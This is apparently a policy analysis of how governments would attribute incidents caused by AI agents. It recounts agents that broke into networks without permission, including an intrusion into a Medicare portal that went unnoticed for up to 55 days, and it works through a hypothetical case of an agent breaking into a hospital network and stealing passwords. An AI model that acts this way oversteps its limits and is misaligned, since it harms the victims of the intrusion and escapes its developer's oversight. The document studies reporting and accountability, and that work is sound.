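There is a good argument that governments will be quicker to recognise unauthorised AI actions than they were to accuse Russia or China, at least when the developer is a domestic company. A company has no army and cannot expel diplomats or cut off rare earths, and investigators can demand its records, question its staff and prosecute it.

Victims can also disclose an attack themselves, without waiting for an official to decide, as Hugging Face did before it knew who was responsible. If the victim is abroad, its government may announce the attack too. The US government could not have kept the Medicare intrusion secret, because the Australian government had its own reasons to announce it. A large gap in this argument is that many victims of the 2026 incidents didn't know they were victims.

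Reporting laws are supposed to fill part of that gap. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all place reporting duties on developers. How much these duties speed up public attribution depends on when the deadline starts, who receives the report and whether anyone must tell the public.

A reporting deadline could have meaningfully shortened the delay in the Medicare case, but most of it would have remained. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September. If a law had required it to tell the victim within two weeks of discovery, the report would have arrived by 26 August, 15 days earlier. If the Australian government had then taken the same 14 days to speak, the public would have known by 9 September, 83 days after the intrusion instead of 98. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agent had done. A duty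 to report can't help until someone finds the incident, but a duty to monitor agents and search old records might lead to finding it sooner.

Who receives a developer's report matters as much as when it is due. A developer can meet its deadline by reporting to a regulator that has no duty to tell the victim, and a state regulator may not think to call the federal officials who deal with foreign governments. A confidential report also lets officials stay silent, though it makes their silence harder to defend later because it will show what they knew and when.

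None of these duties would make a Chinese ministry's hackers report an attack. A Chinese developer that had lost control of a system in an American network would answer first to Beijing. Reporting laws therefore help most when the system belongs to a domestic developer, which is the case where fear of foreign retaliation is already lowest.

### The pressures and culprits side by side

The table applies to the present American administration. Its entries are judgements based on the older cases, and another government could have different reasons to delay. Australia, for example, had no AI boom of comparable size to protect when it criticised OpenAI.

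| | Foreign state using AI | Chinese developer's system | American developer's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of escalation | High | Moderate, and higher if officials cannot exclude an order | Low; if the victim is foreign, a reason to speak |
| Partisan cost of naming | Low, since it supports the case for staying ahead | Mixed | High |
| Economic interest in silence | Trade truce and mineral supplies | Trade truce and mineral supplies | Share prices and investment in AI |
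| Main holder of the evidence | Intelligence agencies and the developer of the model | The Chinese company | The American company |
| Who is likely to speak first | A developer or security firm | Uncertain | The victim or the developer |

Of the three, a foreign state may well be the easiest for the US government to name, despite the fear of escalation, because officials have practice at it and the accusation fits their policy. The Chinese developer's system looks hardest to name because the government would have the weakest evidence, could not threaten the culprit directly, and could not be sure that Beijing was innocent.

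### A hypothetical incident four weeks before a summit

Suppose that on day 1 an AI agent breaks into the network of an American hospital group and disables its appointment system. The president is due to meet Xi on day 29. The group notices at once, tells its patients about the attack on day 2, and calls the FBI. By day 5 investigators agree that an AI agent carried out the attack. The dates are invented, and the officials' decisions are conjecture based on the cases of 2014 to 2026.

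**A Chinese ministry's hackers used an American model.** On day 9 the model's developer finds the accounts behind the agent and gives the details to the FBI. The intelligence agencies match them to a known group, and by day 20 they have moderate confidence that the ministry directs it. Some officials want to wait for high confidence, which would also delay the announcement until after the summit. Others point out that the Justice Department accused state-sponsored hackers a month before Xi's visit in September 2026, and the visit went ahead. The government most likely names the group within a few weeks of day 20, through criminal charges or a seizure of domains, but does not sanction the ministry itself. The developer may publish first.

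**A Chinese developer's agent acted without permission.** By day 10 investigators have traced the agent to servers that a Chinese AI company rents. They find no sign that anyone ordered the attack, but they would not expect to find one even if someone had. On day 12 they use the incident channel. Beijing replies on day 18 that the company knows nothing about the attack, and asks for the evidence. Handing it over would show how the Americans traced the agent. Officials have 11 days left and cannot prove their suspicion, and the president doesn't want to insult his host. They might publish a technical alert that names no one, and they might raise the matter privately at the summit. They seem unlikely to make a firm accusation before day 29.

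If Beijing had used the channel on day 1, before the hospital's announcement, the two governments could have agreed within days on what had happened.

**An American developer's agent acted without permission.** On day 9 the developer finds the hospital's stolen passwords in its records and calls the hospital. It admits this publicly on day 12, partly because hundreds of its employees could tell a reporter. The summit hardly matters. The health department assures patients that their records are safe, the White House says little, and members of Congress demand answers. The public learns who was responsible sooner than in the other two versions, though the government may never formally accuse anyone.

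| Culprit | When investigators know | First public name | Likely official statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ministry | Day 20 | Around the time of the summit | Charges or seized domains; no sanctions on the ministry |
| Chinese developer | The company by day 10; whether there was an order, perhaps never | After the summit, if at all | A technical alert without a name |
| American developer | Day 9 | Day 12, from the developer | Reassurance, with no accusation |

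The hypothetical assumes that the hospital noticed the intrusion. If the hospital had missed it, as the managers of the Medicare portal missed theirs, and the developer had taken 55 days to find it, the summit would have ended nearly four weeks before any official had a decision to make.

### Whether anyone would heed the warning

Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes "will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He was talking about military systems, so extending his view to runaway agents is conjecture. He also thinks researchers have yet to describe concretely how an AI error could start or worsen a war, and he wants them to do so before such an error happens. If he is right that concrete descriptions are needed, a warning that describes a specific chain of events should be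 more effective than a general one.

The failed talks of 2024 fit his view. American officials warned about a danger that had not yet materialized, and the Chinese delegation treated it as theoretical. By November 2026, Xi was telling Trump that their countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

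Sullivan is more hopeful. He said in May 2026 that the Trump administration's lack of interest in talks on AI had "all changed in the past few weeks", after Mythos appeared. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, quoted in VOA, also thinks the two governments can realistically begin by comparing how they see the risks and what each can do at home. Leaders can evidently change their minds quickly, but it took a working model with alarming abilities, and the change so far consists mostly of talks. Trump still opposed new restrictions the same month he said "we have to watch it".

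The chip limits are a small case for comparing private warnings with public ones. Bessent complained that Lutnick had not acted against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, despite months of warnings from national security officials. Then the press reported Huang's relationship with a woman who worked there, and the new rule came out that same month. Bessent is Lutnick's rival and not a neutral witness, and officials had been discussing the restrictions well before the scandal. Even so, the public scandal seems to have led to action within days, after months of internal warnings had not.

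Public warnings could lose this force if governments issue them too often. A voter who has heard about copied Census data and a deleted German wiki might ignore the announcement about the hospital. Australia's experience gives some reason to doubt that, because ministers there took the intrusion seriously even though the government called it minor.
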